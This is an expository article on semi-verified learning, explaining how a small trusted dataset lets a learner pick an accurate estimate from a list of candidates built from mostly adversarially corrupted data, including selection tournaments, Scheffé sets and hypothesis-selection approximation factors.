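# Semi-verified learning: using a small trusted dataset to learn from mostly corrupted data

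## What is semi-verified learning?

Semi-verified learning is a problem in statistics and the theory of machine learning. A learner has a large dataset, most of which may be mistaken or fake, and a few examples that somebody has checked. The problem is to determine how much the learner can recover from the large dataset with the help of the checked examples. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) named the problem and gave the first general results for it in *Learning from Untrusted Data*.

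A learner has a thousand measurements of some quantity, five hundred around 0 and five hundred around 10. Both clusters have the same bell shape, with a standard deviation of 1. One cluster is real, and an opponent made the other by copying the real one's shape and shifting it. The learner wants the mean of the real measurements but cannot tell from the data which cluster is real. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million measurements would only show the same two clusters in finer detail. A survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), makes the general point that even a learner who knew the exact distribution of the samples could not tell which cluster was the right one.

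Suppose the learner now gets one measurement that is certainly real, and it reads 9.4. If the real cluster were the one around 0, a reading above 5 would occur only about three times in ten million. So the real mean is close to 10, and the five hundred measurements there, which were no use before, now determine it to within about 0.05. The clean reading alone could not do that, since a single draw typically misses the mean by about 1. This example is easy because the opponent left the two clusters far apart and kept its own points out of the real one. An opponent could instead put some fake points near the real cluster to shift the estimate of its mean, and much of the theory is about how large that shift can be.

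### The setting

The target distribution p* is the distribution the learner wants to learn about. The untrusted data consist of n points, of which αn are independent draws from p*. The reliable fraction α was 1/2 in the example, but it may be 1/10 or 1/100. The learner doesn't know which points are reliable. The remaining (1 − α)n points can be arbitrary, and may come from careless people, broken sensors, or an adversary who wants to hide p*.

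Charikar and colleagues let the adversary see the good points before it chooses its own, as do Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*. The adversary can therefore see where the real sample happens to be thin or lopsided and place its fakes accordingly. It cannot delete real points. In some other work on corrupted data it can, because it starts with n honest points and picks (1 − α)n of them to overwrite. In the longer version of their paper, Charikar and colleagues (2016) note that this change worsens their error bounds by a factor of at most 1/√α, which is 2 when a quarter of the data is reliable.

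The learner tries to estimate some parameter of p*, most often its mean, though the same framework covers regression coefficients and whole probability densities. The learner must assume something about p*, because otherwise any fake point could pass for a real one. A common assumption is that the real data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Fake points that resemble the real ones then do little harm, and those that would shift the estimate a lot must lie far from the real points, where an algorithm can separate them into their own cluster.

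### Why one answer is not enough

If more than half of the data is reliable, the real points have a majority and a single answer is possible. The Tukey median, a version of the median for many dimensions, then finds the mean of a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) with an error proportional to the corrupted share, according to *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017). *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) shows how this gets harder as the reliable share, α, falls toward one half. With (1 − α)n corrupted points among n, the expected error is at least half of the best that (2α − 1)n clean points would allow, and that number of points reaches zero at α = 1/2. Roughly speaking, each fake point cancels a real one. When α is 1/10, an adversary can plant nine clusters of the same size and shape as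 the real one, and any of the ten means fits the data equally well. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) calls finding the one right mean "ill-posed" when α is below one half, so the best a learner can do in this example is to list all ten.

In list-decodable learning, a problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers with the guarantee that at least one is accurate to within error ε. The output doesn't indicate which one. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea in 2008 for clustering. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that receives a badly garbled message may return a short list of possible messages instead of one.

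Charikar and colleagues give a simple argument that a short list is enough even when the adversary can arrange most of the data as it likes. Call a set of at least αn points stable if every subset of at least α²n/2 of them has a mean within ε of the whole set's mean. Collect stable sets one at a time, adding a new one only if it shares at most α²n/2 points with each set already collected, until no more can be added. Because the sets are large and overlap little, the collection contains at most 2/α of them. Suppose that the real points also form a stable set, as well-behaved data do. Then they must share more than α²n/2 points with some set in the collection, since otherwise they could be added to it. The mean of the shared points is within ε of both the mean of the real points and the mean of that collected set, so one of at most 2/α candidate means is within 2ε of the mean of the real points.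 For α = 1/10, there are at most twenty candidates. The procedure takes exponential time, and much of the later work went into finding faster ones.

### The semi-verified model

A learner that must give one answer needs outside information. In the semi-verified model, this information is a trusted set of k verified examples that are guaranteed to come from p*. The learner also observes n untrusted points, of which an unknown αn reflect p* and the rest are arbitrary. Usually k is far smaller than n.

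In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) describe the same situation by giving the i-th data point a known corruption rate λ_i, the probability that an arbitrary value has replaced it. In the semi-verified case, the rate is 0 for the verified examples and close to 1 for the rest. If every rate were 1/2 or more, estimation would in general be impossible, but a small number of points with rate 0 can be enough to make it possible.

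The list and the trusted set are to some extent interchangeable. A learner with m candidates can find the one that best fits the trusted data using on the order of log m verified examples. Conversely, a learner with no verified examples can produce a list using a method that needs k of them. It draws k points at random from the untrusted data, treats them as verified, runs the method, and repeats this about (1/α)^k times, so that at least one draw probably contains only real points. With α = 1/10, this gives about a hundred candidates for k = 2 but ten billion for k = 10, so it is practical only when the method needs very few verified examples.

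Charikar and colleagues modelled the definition on semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones, and the question is whether the unlabelled examples reduce the number of labels needed. In semi-verified learning, the question is whether the untrusted data reduce the number of verified examples needed. They cannot do so if they could be anything, so the learner has to assume that a fraction α of them comes from p*, and this assumption has to come from outside the data. The learner need not know α exactly, because Charikar and colleagues' clustering algorithm works with any value that does not exceed the true fraction.

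The practical motive for semi-verified learning was the cost of accurate data. The same money can often buy either a small accurate dataset or a large unreliable one. To use invented figures, a thousand dollars might buy 100 examples checked by an expert at ten dollars each, or 100,000 unchecked examples at a cent each, of which perhaps a tenth are sound. The second dataset would contain a hundred times as many good examples, but the buyer wouldn't know which they were. The semi-verified model covers the case where the buyer spends most of the money on unreliable data and the rest on checking a small amount. Charikar and colleagues had in mind crowdsourced answers, unreliable sensors, and security, since an attacker may control part of the data that a system learns from. The model also applies to text collected from the web.

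### Error, failure probability, dimension and total variation distance

The error ε is the distance between the learner's answer and the truth. If the true mean is 10 and the learner answers 9.7, the error is 0.3. For yes-or-no questions, the natural measure is the share of wrong answers. *A Data Prism* (2017) studies a crowd of workers who each judge a random selection of true-or-false statements, where only a fraction α of the workers are reliable. In that setting, an ε of 0.05 on a thousand statements allows fifty mistakes.

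Any method that depends on random data can fail, so results also include a failure probability δ, the chance that the error exceeds ε. In the two-cluster example, δ was tiny because the clusters were ten standard deviations apart. If they had been only two standard deviations apart, a single verified measurement would have fallen nearer to the wrong cluster about 16 per cent of the time.

The dimension d is the number of coordinates in each data point. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has d = 10,000. When d is large, a single example is a poor estimate of the mean. If every coordinate is off by about σ, the whole point is off by about σ√d, which is 100σ for the image.

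Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For distributions on a finite set, Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, write it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the individual probabilities. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are at distance ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. It is useful for checking whether an error that sounds small really is small. Two bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart are at distance 0.38, and at three standard deviations the distance is 0.87.

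### The two baselines

A method for semi-verified learning is useful only if it does better than both learning from the trusted set alone and learning from the untrusted data alone. Chen and colleagues state the goal the same way.

A learner that uses the trusted set alone discards the n untrusted points and averages the k verified ones. For clean Gaussian data, the error is about σ√(d/k), a standard rate that appears, for instance, in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026). With d = 10,000, a hundred verified images leave an error of about 10σ, and reducing it to σ takes about 10,000 images. Even in one dimension, estimating the bias of a coin to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, so an accuracy of one percentage point requires roughly ten thousand verified flips.

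What a learner can get from the untrusted data alone depends on whether α exceeds one half. Charikar and colleagues prove that if n is at least d/α, an efficient algorithm can output a list of O(1/α) candidate means, one of which has error O(σ√(log(2/α)/α)), where O(·) hides a constant factor. If α is at least 0.51, the list can have length one. If α is 1/2 or less, the guarantee still holds for the list, but a learner who picks at random from ten candidates may have only a one in ten chance of picking the good one.

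The combination is attractive because the error bound for the list does not grow with d. For α = 1/10, the bound is about 5.5σ, leaving out the constant. A learner using only verified images would need about 330 of them to match that at d = 10,000, and about 33,000 at d = 1,000,000. Choosing from a list of roughly ten candidates takes only a handful of verified images.

An error of 5.5σ is still large, because if p* is Gaussian, an estimate that far off describes a distribution that barely overlaps with the real one. Gaussian data allow a better list, with an error of order √log(1/α), but Chen and colleagues point out that even then the total variation distance approaches 1 as α shrinks. In low dimension, the verified data alone can give a smaller error than 5.5σ. When d = 1, a single verified measurement has an error of about σ, so the worst-case guarantee for the untrusted data adds nothing.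 The untrusted data helped so much in the two-cluster example only because the opponent's corruption was far from the worst case.

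## How do a few verified examples pick one answer from a list?

Semi-verified learning usually works in two stages. An algorithm first reduces the untrusted data to a list of m candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The learner then uses its k verified examples to choose one. In the two-cluster example, the candidates were 0 and 10, and the verified reading of 9.4 was above their midpoint of 5, so the learner chose 10. The same idea works with thousands of candidates in ten thousand dimensions.

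Charikar and colleagues put forward this reduction informally, and Chen and colleagues give a short proof for the mean of a Gaussian.

### Building the list

The search through stable sets produces a short list but takes exponential time. The University of Washington lecture notes *Efficient algorithms for list-decodable mean estimation* (2025) explain a fast method that starts from a very crude one. The crude method draws 100/α points at random from the untrusted data and treats each as a candidate mean. At least one of them is almost certainly real, and if the real points have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, a real point is typically about √d from the mean. For α = 1/10 and d = 10,000, this gives a thousand candidates, and the best of them is off by about 100.

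A learner with even one verified example gains nothing from that list, since the example is itself only about 100 from the mean. But the crude method is much more accurate in fewer dimensions: with 100 instead of 10,000, its error would be about 10. So the algorithm looks for a small set of directions that captures nearly all of the real mean.

The algorithm starts by shifting the data so that its average is 0. If the real mean μ is far from 0, the real points alone give the dataset a variance of roughly α‖μ‖² in the direction of μ. So in directions where the dataset varies little, the real mean is at most about 1/√α from 0, and the algorithm can ignore those directions. If no more than about 10/α high-variance directions remain, it applies the crude method within them.

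If more high-variance directions remain, fake points must be causing them, because 1/α tight clusters can produce only about 1/α such directions. The algorithm then scores each point by its squared length along the high-variance directions and randomly deletes points with probability proportional to their scores. Real points have less than half the average score, so they are deleted more slowly and the fraction of real points rises. The algorithm deletes some real points too, but at least α²n remain, and their mean is still within O(1/√α) of the original mean. The final list has O(1/α) candidates, one of which has an error of O(1/√α), regardless of the dimension.

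### The test between two candidates

Suppose now that p* is a Gaussian with mean μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that one candidate on the list, μ*, is within ε of μ. The learner doesn't know which candidate this is. To compare two candidates a and b, it projects each verified point onto the line through them, which means taking the nearest point on that line. It then measures how far each projection lies from the midpoint, counting the direction of a as positive. For a verified point X, the resulting number is

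Y = ⟨X − (a + b)/2, (a − b)/‖a − b‖⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. If the average of the k numbers is positive, a wins, and otherwise b wins.

The learner runs this test on every pair of candidates at least 4ε apart. It then outputs any candidate that has lost no test.

Suppose ε = 2 and a rival is 8 away from μ*, the smallest distance at which the two are compared. In the worst case for μ*, the true mean lies 2 away from it in the direction of the rival. If μ* is at 0 on the line through them, the true mean is at 2, the midpoint at 4 and the rival at 8. The average of four verified points has a standard deviation of 1/2 around the true mean, so μ* loses only if the average reaches the midpoint by being at least four standard deviations too high, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

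### Why an undefeated candidate is close to the truth

The general proof follows the same steps. Let D be the distance between μ* and a rival, so the midpoint is D/2 from μ*. Projection never increases a distance, so the projection of μ onto the line is at most ε from μ*. It lies on the μ* side of the midpoint, with a margin of at least D/2 − ε. When D is at least 4ε, the margin is at least ε.

The average of the k projected points follows a bell curve centred on the projection of μ, with a standard deviation of 1/√k. For μ* to lose, this average must stray by at least ε towards the rival. By the standard bound on the tail of a bell curve, the probability of this is at most exp(−kε²/2). (The calculation assumes that the verified points really come from p*, since any bias in the trusted set would use up part of the margin.)

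μ* has at most m − 1 rivals. The probability that it loses to at least one of them is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is less than m·exp(−kε²/2). This is at most δ if

k ≥ 2 ln(m/δ)/ε².

So with probability at least 1 − δ, μ* is undefeated and the learner has a candidate to output. The learner may output a different candidate, because several can be undefeated. But every candidate at a distance of 4ε or more from μ* has lost to μ*, so the output is within 4ε of μ*. Since μ* is within ε of μ, the final error is at most 5ε.

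Chen and colleagues state a looser bound of 8ε and remove the factor of 8 by starting with a list that is eight times as accurate. With the tighter bound, a list five times as accurate would be enough, and it would be much shorter.

The guarantee requires the first stage to have produced a list with at least one good candidate. If it didn't, the tests may still leave a candidate undefeated, and that candidate will be bad. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most δ plus the probability that the list contains no good candidate.

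### How many verified points this takes

Take ε = 2 and δ = 0.01. A list of 20 candidates, the most that the stable-set argument allows for α = 1/10, requires 2 ln(2,000)/4 = 3.8 verified points, so four are enough. A list of 2,000 requires 6.1, so seven are enough. In both cases the final error is at most 10.

A learner that simply averages its verified points needs about 100 of them to reach the same error when d = 10,000. An error of 10 standard deviations is still very poor, and reducing it takes more verified points under either method:

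| Error of the best candidate (ε) | Guaranteed final error (5ε) | Verified points, 20 candidates | Verified points, 2,000 candidates | Verified points, averaging alone (d = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 25 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 61 | 98 | 1,600 |

If the list's length stays fixed, halving ε roughly quadruples every requirement, so selection's advantage over averaging stays about the same from row to row. But a more accurate list generally has to be longer. Chen and colleagues prove that, against a worst-case adversary, log m must grow in proportion to 1/ε² when ε is small. Halving ε then multiplies the number of verified points needed by about 16 for selection but only about 4 for averaging, so selection's advantage shrinks.

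The formula slightly overestimates how many verified points are needed because it uses a simple bound on the tail of the bell curve. With the exact tail probabilities and ε = 2, three verified points are enough for 20 candidates and five for 2,000.

### Why the number grows with log m and not with d

Each additional verified point multiplies the bound on the chance of losing a test by exp(−ε²/2), which is about 0.135 for ε = 2. One more point therefore allows a list about 7.4 times as long with the same overall risk, which is why a list a hundred times as long needed only three more points.

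It also helps that only the tests involving μ* matter. A list of 2,000 candidates has almost two million pairs, but only 1,999 include μ*. The proof requires only that μ* win those tests, so bad candidates can beat one another in any pattern.

The number of verified points needed does not depend on the dimension, because each test uses only one direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a verified point is about 100 from the true mean, but the error is only about 1 in each direction. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) bounds the chance that an average of k points is off by more than t. Along one fixed direction, the chance is at most 4·exp(−Bkt²), where B is a constant. For the length of the whole error, the bound is 4·exp(Ad − Bkt²), where d is the dimension and A is another constant. The term Ad is there because the average must be accurate in all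 directions at once, and outweighing it takes on the order of d/t² points. Learning a Gaussian's mean from clean samples alone, to within a total variation distance of ε, requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

The projected average falls on a's side of the midpoint exactly when the average of the verified points is closer to a than to b. The candidate nearest to that average therefore wins all its tests, so the learner can output it without running the tournament.

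The average of the verified points can identify the better candidate even when the average itself is inaccurate. With four verified points in 10,000 dimensions, the average is about 50 from the true mean. A candidate with an error of 2 is then typically about √(50² + 2²) = 50.04 from the average, and one with an error of 20 is about √(50² + 20²) = 53.9 from it. The average's error adds almost the same amount to both squared distances, so it has little effect on which candidate is closer.

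### Other distributions and other problems

The logarithmic growth in the number of verified points depends on the tails of p*. The proof requires that the projected average fall far from its mean only with exponentially small probability, which also holds for other distributions with tails as light as a Gaussian's. If the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of losing a test by 1/(kε²). The number of verified points needed then grows in proportion to m, so 20 candidates at ε = 2 and δ = 0.01 would require about 500. The learner can restore logarithmic growth by splitting the verified points into groups, averaging each group, and using the median of the group averages on each line.

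The tournament is more flexible than the nearest-candidate rule because the learner can replace the average with any one-dimensional estimator. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) does this for Gaussian samples that share a mean but of which only a fraction α have bounded noise. One very noisy sample could ruin a plain average, so for each pair of candidates, the algorithm uses a method designed for such data to estimate where the true mean falls on the line through them. It disqualifies a candidate that is clearly further from this estimate than its rival. If the one-dimensional method has an error of at most f, the final choice has an error of at most 4f plus twice the best candidate's error. The algorithm doesn't need to know how accurate the best candidate is, whereas the 4ε rule requires a value for ε.

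A similar test works for linear regression, where the goal is to find the coefficients w₀ that predict an output from several inputs. To compare two candidates w and w′, the algorithm in *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (2023) computes the gradient of the squared prediction error at w, averages it over the samples, and projects it onto w − w′. If w is close to w₀, the gradient and its projection are small. If w′ is close instead, the projection is at least on the order of ‖w − w′‖². A threshold of ‖w − w′‖²/4 separates the two cases. With noise of size σ in the outputs, the number of samples needed is on the order of max(1, σ²/ε²)·log(m/δ), which again doesn't depend on d.

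### Near-duplicate candidates

Lists often contain several versions of nearly the same answer. Charikar and colleagues point out that an adversary can place a fake cluster very close to the real one. An algorithm must then either merge the two or risk splitting the real cluster.

Verified examples can't reliably separate candidates that are very close together. If μ* is exactly right and a near-duplicate lies 0.1 away, a test with four verified points would pick the near-duplicate about 46 per cent of the time. With many near-duplicates in different directions, μ* would almost certainly lose to one of them, but the proof requires that μ* never lose a comparison. The method therefore skips pairs less than 4ε apart.

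It doesn't matter which duplicate the learner picks. If μ* has an error of 2, a candidate 0.1 away from it has an error of at most 2.1. The only drawback of duplicates is a longer list, and at ε = 2, doubling the list's length adds about a third of a point to the number of verified points needed.

### Why the verified points must be new to the list

The proof assumes that the candidates are fixed before the verified points are drawn. Suppose a learner breaks this assumption by taking four verified points in 10,000 dimensions and adding their average to the list. The new candidate has an error of about 50. The tests compare two candidates by projecting the same average onto the line between them, and on every line through the new candidate, the projection falls exactly on that candidate. It therefore beats every other candidate, including μ*, and the learner ends up with an error of about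 50 instead of the guaranteed maximum of 10.

A learner that uses some verified points to build the list should therefore set others aside for the selection. The algorithm in *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* applies this rule to its own samples, taking the points of one batch as candidates and choosing among them with a second, independent batch.

The adversary can create the same problem. If it knows the verified points before it chooses its fakes, it can put a cluster of αn fake points around their average. Even an algorithm that never looks at the trusted set will then list that average as a candidate, and the candidate will win. Chen and colleagues assume that the trusted points are independent draws from p*, and the proof also requires them to be independent of the list. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect the verified examples after the untrusted data is final.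 If the trusted set was publicly available beforehand, the adversary could have used it to choose the fakes.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* deals with a related difficulty, in a setting where most of the data is clean but the adversary sees all the samples before corrupting some. Randomly splitting the samples into one part for building the list and another for testing doesn't make the parts independent, because the adversary has seen both. The paper instead chooses candidates only from a finite set fixed in advance, and makes the tests reliable for every pair in that set. The number of test samples then grows with the logarithm of the size of the whole set, not just the list. For means in d dimensions, a fine enough grid has exponentially many points in d, so the logarithm is proportional to d. A semi-verified learner using this method would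 lose most of its advantage over averaging the verified examples.

The list can also come to depend on the verified points gradually. Someone might select a candidate, find the result unsatisfactory, adjust the list-building algorithm and select again with the same points. After the first round, the list reflects which candidates happened to do well on those points. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that such reuse can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out data, and gives an algorithm that provably avoids this over many rounds of checking.

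## How is the choice made when no candidate is exactly right?

The projection test for Gaussian means works because the learner knows the shape of p* and lacks only its centre. Often the learner doesn't know the shape either. The candidates may be whole distributions q₁, …, q_m of different kinds, and p* may match none of them. Hypothesis selection is the problem of choosing well anyway. The learner sees k verified points and must output a distribution q that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

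TV(p*, q) ≤ C·OPT + ε.

Here TV is the total variation distance, OPT is the distance from p* to the closest candidate, and the constant C is the approximation factor. More verified points make ε smaller but leave C·OPT unchanged. For this reason, Aliakbarpour, Bun and Smith (2024) argue in *Optimal Hypothesis Selection in (Almost) Linear Time* that even a constant-factor improvement in C is significant. If the best candidate is 0.1 from p*, a rule with C = 3 guarantees an error of at most 0.3 plus ε. With C = 9 the guarantee is 0.9 plus ε, which is nearly worthless because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

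Choosing the candidate with the smallest estimated distance from p* fails when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose that p* is uniform over a million outcomes, one candidate is exactly p*, and the learner has 500 verified points. The points cover at most 500 outcomes, so their empirical distribution is at least 0.9995 away from the correct candidate. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, note that the number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows with the number of outcomes, so no finite sample is enough for real-valued data. A learner can still find a candidate that is nearly the closest to p*.

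### The Scheffé set

To compare two candidates a and b, the learner uses only their Scheffé set A, the set of outcomes to which a gives more probability than b does. The gap a(A) − b(A) equals TV(a, b), and no other set has a larger gap. The learner computes the share of verified points that fall in A, and the candidate whose probability for A is closer to that share wins the comparison.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, with a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and b = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The Scheffé set contains only the first outcome, which has probability 0.5 under a and 0.2 under b. If 9 of 20 verified points fall on that outcome, the sample's share is 0.45, which is 0.05 from a's value and 0.25 from b's, so a wins. Seven points would produce a tie. Even if a were exactly right, it would lose about 6 per cent of the time with a sample this small.

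The test doesn't depend on how the other eleven points fall. Suppose they all land on the third outcome, so that the sample is (0.45, 0, 0.55). The sample is then closer to b (distance 0.30) than to a (distance 0.35), but the test still chooses a. The method allows such mistakes because a single share is easy to estimate from a few points, however many outcomes there are.

The mistakes are also limited in size because, sampling error aside, the winner is at most three times as far from p* as the loser. If a beats b, then a(A) is at least as close to p*(A) as b(A) is, and b(A) is within TV(b, p*) of p*(A). So a(A) and b(A) differ by at most 2·TV(b, p*). This difference equals TV(a, b), so the triangle inequality gives TV(a, p*) ≤ 3·TV(b, p*).

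For two Gaussians with the same spread, the Scheffé set is the half-space on a's side of the midpoint, so the Scheffé test counts the points on each side, while the projection test averages their positions. But a guarantee of 3·OPT in total variation is useless once OPT reaches 1/3, because total variation distance is never more than 1. For Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the best candidate's mean is within about 0.86 of the true mean. The projection test gave useful guarantees for the mean even when the best candidate was off by 2.

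### The tournament

With more than two candidates, the learner can test every pair and output the candidate with the most wins. This rule is called the Scheffé tournament and has an approximation factor of 9. Devroye and Lugosi (2001) analysed it in *Combinatorial Methods in Density Estimation*.

The factor comes from two tests in a row. Let w be the candidate with the most wins and b the one closest to p*. If w beat b, then w is within 3·OPT of p*. If b beat w, then some candidate c lost to w but did not lose to b. Otherwise b would have beaten w and every candidate that w beat, giving b more wins than w. Because c did not lose to b, c is within 3·OPT of p*. Because w beat c, w is at most three times as far from p* as c is, which puts it within 9·OPT.

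*Density estimation in linear time* (Mahalanabis and Štefankovič, 2007) shows that the factor of 9 can occur even when the learner knows the true probability of every Scheffé set. The list in its example has four candidates, two of them identical. The best candidate is about 1/9 from p* and beats a far candidate that is almost 1 away. The far candidate beats both of the identical ones, and each of those beats the best. The far candidate therefore has two wins and every other candidate has one, so the tournament outputs the far candidate. Duplicates did little harm in the Gaussian selection rule, but they can decide the result when the rule counts wins.

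### The minimum distance estimate

The minimum distance estimate scores each candidate by its largest error, so extra copies of a rival make no difference. Yatracos introduced the method in *Rates of Convergence of Minimum Distance Estimators and Kolmogorov's Entropy* (1985). The learner fixes one Scheffé set for each pair of candidates. A candidate's score W is the largest gap, over the sets that involve it, between the probability it assigns to a set and the share of verified points in that set. The learner outputs the candidate with the lowest score. In the original version, the learner checked each candidate against the sets of all pairs, but Mahalanabis and Štefankovič proved that the sets from the candidate's own pairs are enough.

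To prove the bound, let b be the closest candidate and o the output. Let γ be the sampling error, the largest gap on any Scheffé set between the sample's share and the true probability under p*. If A is the Scheffé set for o and b, then

TV(o, b) = |o(A) − b(A)| ≤ W(o) + W(b) ≤ 2W(b).

The first inequality compares both candidates with the sample's share of A, and the second holds because o has the lowest score. On any set, b's probability is within OPT of the true one, which is within γ of the sample's share, so W(b) ≤ OPT + γ. By the triangle inequality,

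TV(o, p*) ≤ TV(o, b) + TV(b, p*) ≤ 2(OPT + γ) + OPT = 3·OPT + 2γ.

Another example from Mahalanabis and Štefankovič, with numbers filled in, shows that this rule can lose almost a factor of 3. Let p* = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), a = (0, 0.26, 0.5, 0.24) and b = (0.51, 0.24, 0, 0.25). The Scheffé set consists of the second and third outcomes. Its true probability is 0.5, while a gives it 0.76 and b gives it 0.24. Both are off by 0.26, so they tie even with unlimited data, and the rule may choose a, which is 0.74 from p*, over b, which is only 0.26 away.

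The learner can still use the scores to detect a bad list. The winning score is at most OPT + γ, so a high one proves that every candidate is far from p*. In the example, the tied score of 0.26 shows that neither candidate is closer than 0.26. This is useful in the semi-verified setting, where the list may contain no good candidate because the learner overestimated α. But a low score doesn't prove that the list is good. Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2025), in *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?*, point out that even distinguishing a uniform distribution over N outcomes from one at least 2ε away requires on the order of √N/ε² samples. With N a trillion and ε = 0.1, that is about a hundred million.

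### How many verified points this takes

The proof needs the sample's share to be accurate on every Scheffé set at once. For one set, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error above γ by 2·exp(−2kγ²). As in the Gaussian proof, the separate probabilities add up, here over m(m − 1)/2 pairs, to at most m(m − 1)·exp(−2kγ²). This is at most δ if

k ≥ ln(m(m − 1)/δ) / (2γ²).

For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a list of 20 candidates requires 447 verified points and a list of 2,000 requires 910. The final error is then at most 3·OPT + 0.2, where the 0.2 is 2γ because the proof uses the sampling error twice. Reducing the 0.2 to 0.1 takes about four times as many points, 1,788 for the shorter list and 3,640 for the longer one. None of these numbers depends on the dimension or the number of possible outcomes.

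The same rule works with a weaker requirement. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič observe that only the sets involving the closest candidate b need to be accurate, as with μ* in the Gaussian tournament. There are m − 1 of these sets, so with γ = 0.1 again, 332 verified points are enough for 20 candidates and 565 for 2,000.

### Can the factor be lower than three?

In the four-outcome example, a learner could have avoided the bad candidate by noticing that it puts half its probability on an outcome that never occurs. With enough possible outcomes, a learner can't make this check. Bousquet and colleagues gave a proof that no rule returning a member of the list can have a factor below 3 unless the number of samples grows with the number of outcomes. Aamand and colleagues found a subtle error in the proof, corrected it and extended the construction to lists of any length.

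The construction starts from a very large set of outcomes. Each candidate is uniform except in its own two regions, where it gives every outcome slightly more or slightly less than the uniform probability. The target p* closely follows one candidate, whose two regions contain small blocks. In each block, p* changes the probability of one randomly chosen outcome so that the block's total probability is the same as under the uniform distribution. As long as no two verified points fall in the same block, they look like draws from the uniform distribution, whichever candidate p* follows. With a trillion blocks, the learner would need about a million points before two were likely to share a block. Until then it can only guess, and every wrong candidate is about three times as far from p* as the right one.

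The uniform distribution is only about twice as far from p* as the right candidate is, but it isn't on the list. A learner that may output any distribution can therefore do better, and Bousquet and colleagues prove that it can always achieve a factor of 2. It looks for a distribution q that is at least as close to every candidate as p* is, up to ε. Such a distribution exists, because p* is one. The closest candidate b is within OPT of p*, so q is within OPT + ε of b and therefore within 2·OPT + ε of p*. Again, a factor below 2 requires a sample that grows with the number of outcomes.

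The most natural way to choose a distribution outside the list is to mix the candidates, since a mixture needs only one weight per candidate. Mixing helps very little when the list is long. Aamand and colleagues prove that the best factor for mixtures is 3 − 2/m for a list of m candidates, which is 2 for two candidates, 2.9 for 20 and 2.999 for 2,000. In the construction above, no combination of the candidates gives the uniform distribution.

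*Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar, 2026) reaches the factor of 2 with an algorithm whose running time doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. At each outcome, the algorithm takes weighted quantiles of the candidates' probabilities and averages them over many rounds. It then rescales the result to sum to 1, so the output can lie outside the mixtures. The number of verified points grows as log(m/δ)/ε², the same rate as for the minimum distance estimate, but with a much larger constant. For 20 candidates, δ = 0.05 and an additional error of 0.1, the proof allows for about 2.4 million rounds, each using up to one verified point. The minimum distance estimate reaches the same additional error with 1,788 points, but at a factor of 3.

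A learner could instead offset the factor of 3 by using a finer list that reduces OPT to a third of its value. This requires few extra verified points but can take far more computation. For mixtures of c Gaussians, Aliakbarpour and colleagues give a list of roughly γ^(−3c) candidates that comes within γ of every such mixture. With five Gaussians, dividing γ by three makes the list about 14 million times as long. At a sampling error of 0.1, the all-pairs formula then calls for only about 1,650 more verified points, but even a linear-time rule would take about 14 million times as long to run.

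### Running time

Testing all pairs is quick for 20 candidates, which form 190 pairs. With 2,000 candidates and 910 verified points, it takes about 1.8 billion checks of whether a point lies in a set. A computer can still do this easily, but the time grows with the square of the number of candidates, and the high-accuracy lists for Gaussian means can have far more than 2,000.

*Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) gives a linear-time method by treating selection as a search for a maximum. Its comparisons are reliable only when one candidate is more than three times as far from p* as the other, and an adversary may decide the outcome of the others. The factor remains 9. The table compares how running time grows for several rules, ignoring constants and logarithms.

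| Rule | Factor | Running time grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance, sets of all pairs | 3 | m³/ε² |
| Minimum distance, own pairs only (Mahalanabis and Štefankovič) | 3 | m²/ε² |
| Scheffé tournament | 9 | m²/ε² |
| *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* | 9 | m/ε² |
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues | 3 | m/(δ³ε³) |
| Aamand and colleagues | 3 | m/(δε²) |

Aliakbarpour and colleagues were the first to combine a factor of 3 with a running time nearly linear in m without extra information or heavy preparation. Their algorithm keeps a rough underestimate of each candidate's score and works on raising the lowest ones, since a candidate whose estimate is already high can't win. But at δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the term 1/(δ³ε³) is so large that, by the rates in the table, the algorithm is faster than the quadratic rule only for lists of more than about 80,000 candidates.

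The dependence on δ is unusual. Normally a learner can make a method more reliable by running it several times and keeping the best result, and the number of runs needed grows only with log(1/δ). Here, finding the best result is another hypothesis selection problem. Each run may lose a factor of 3, and choosing among the runs may lose another factor of 3, for a combined factor of 9.

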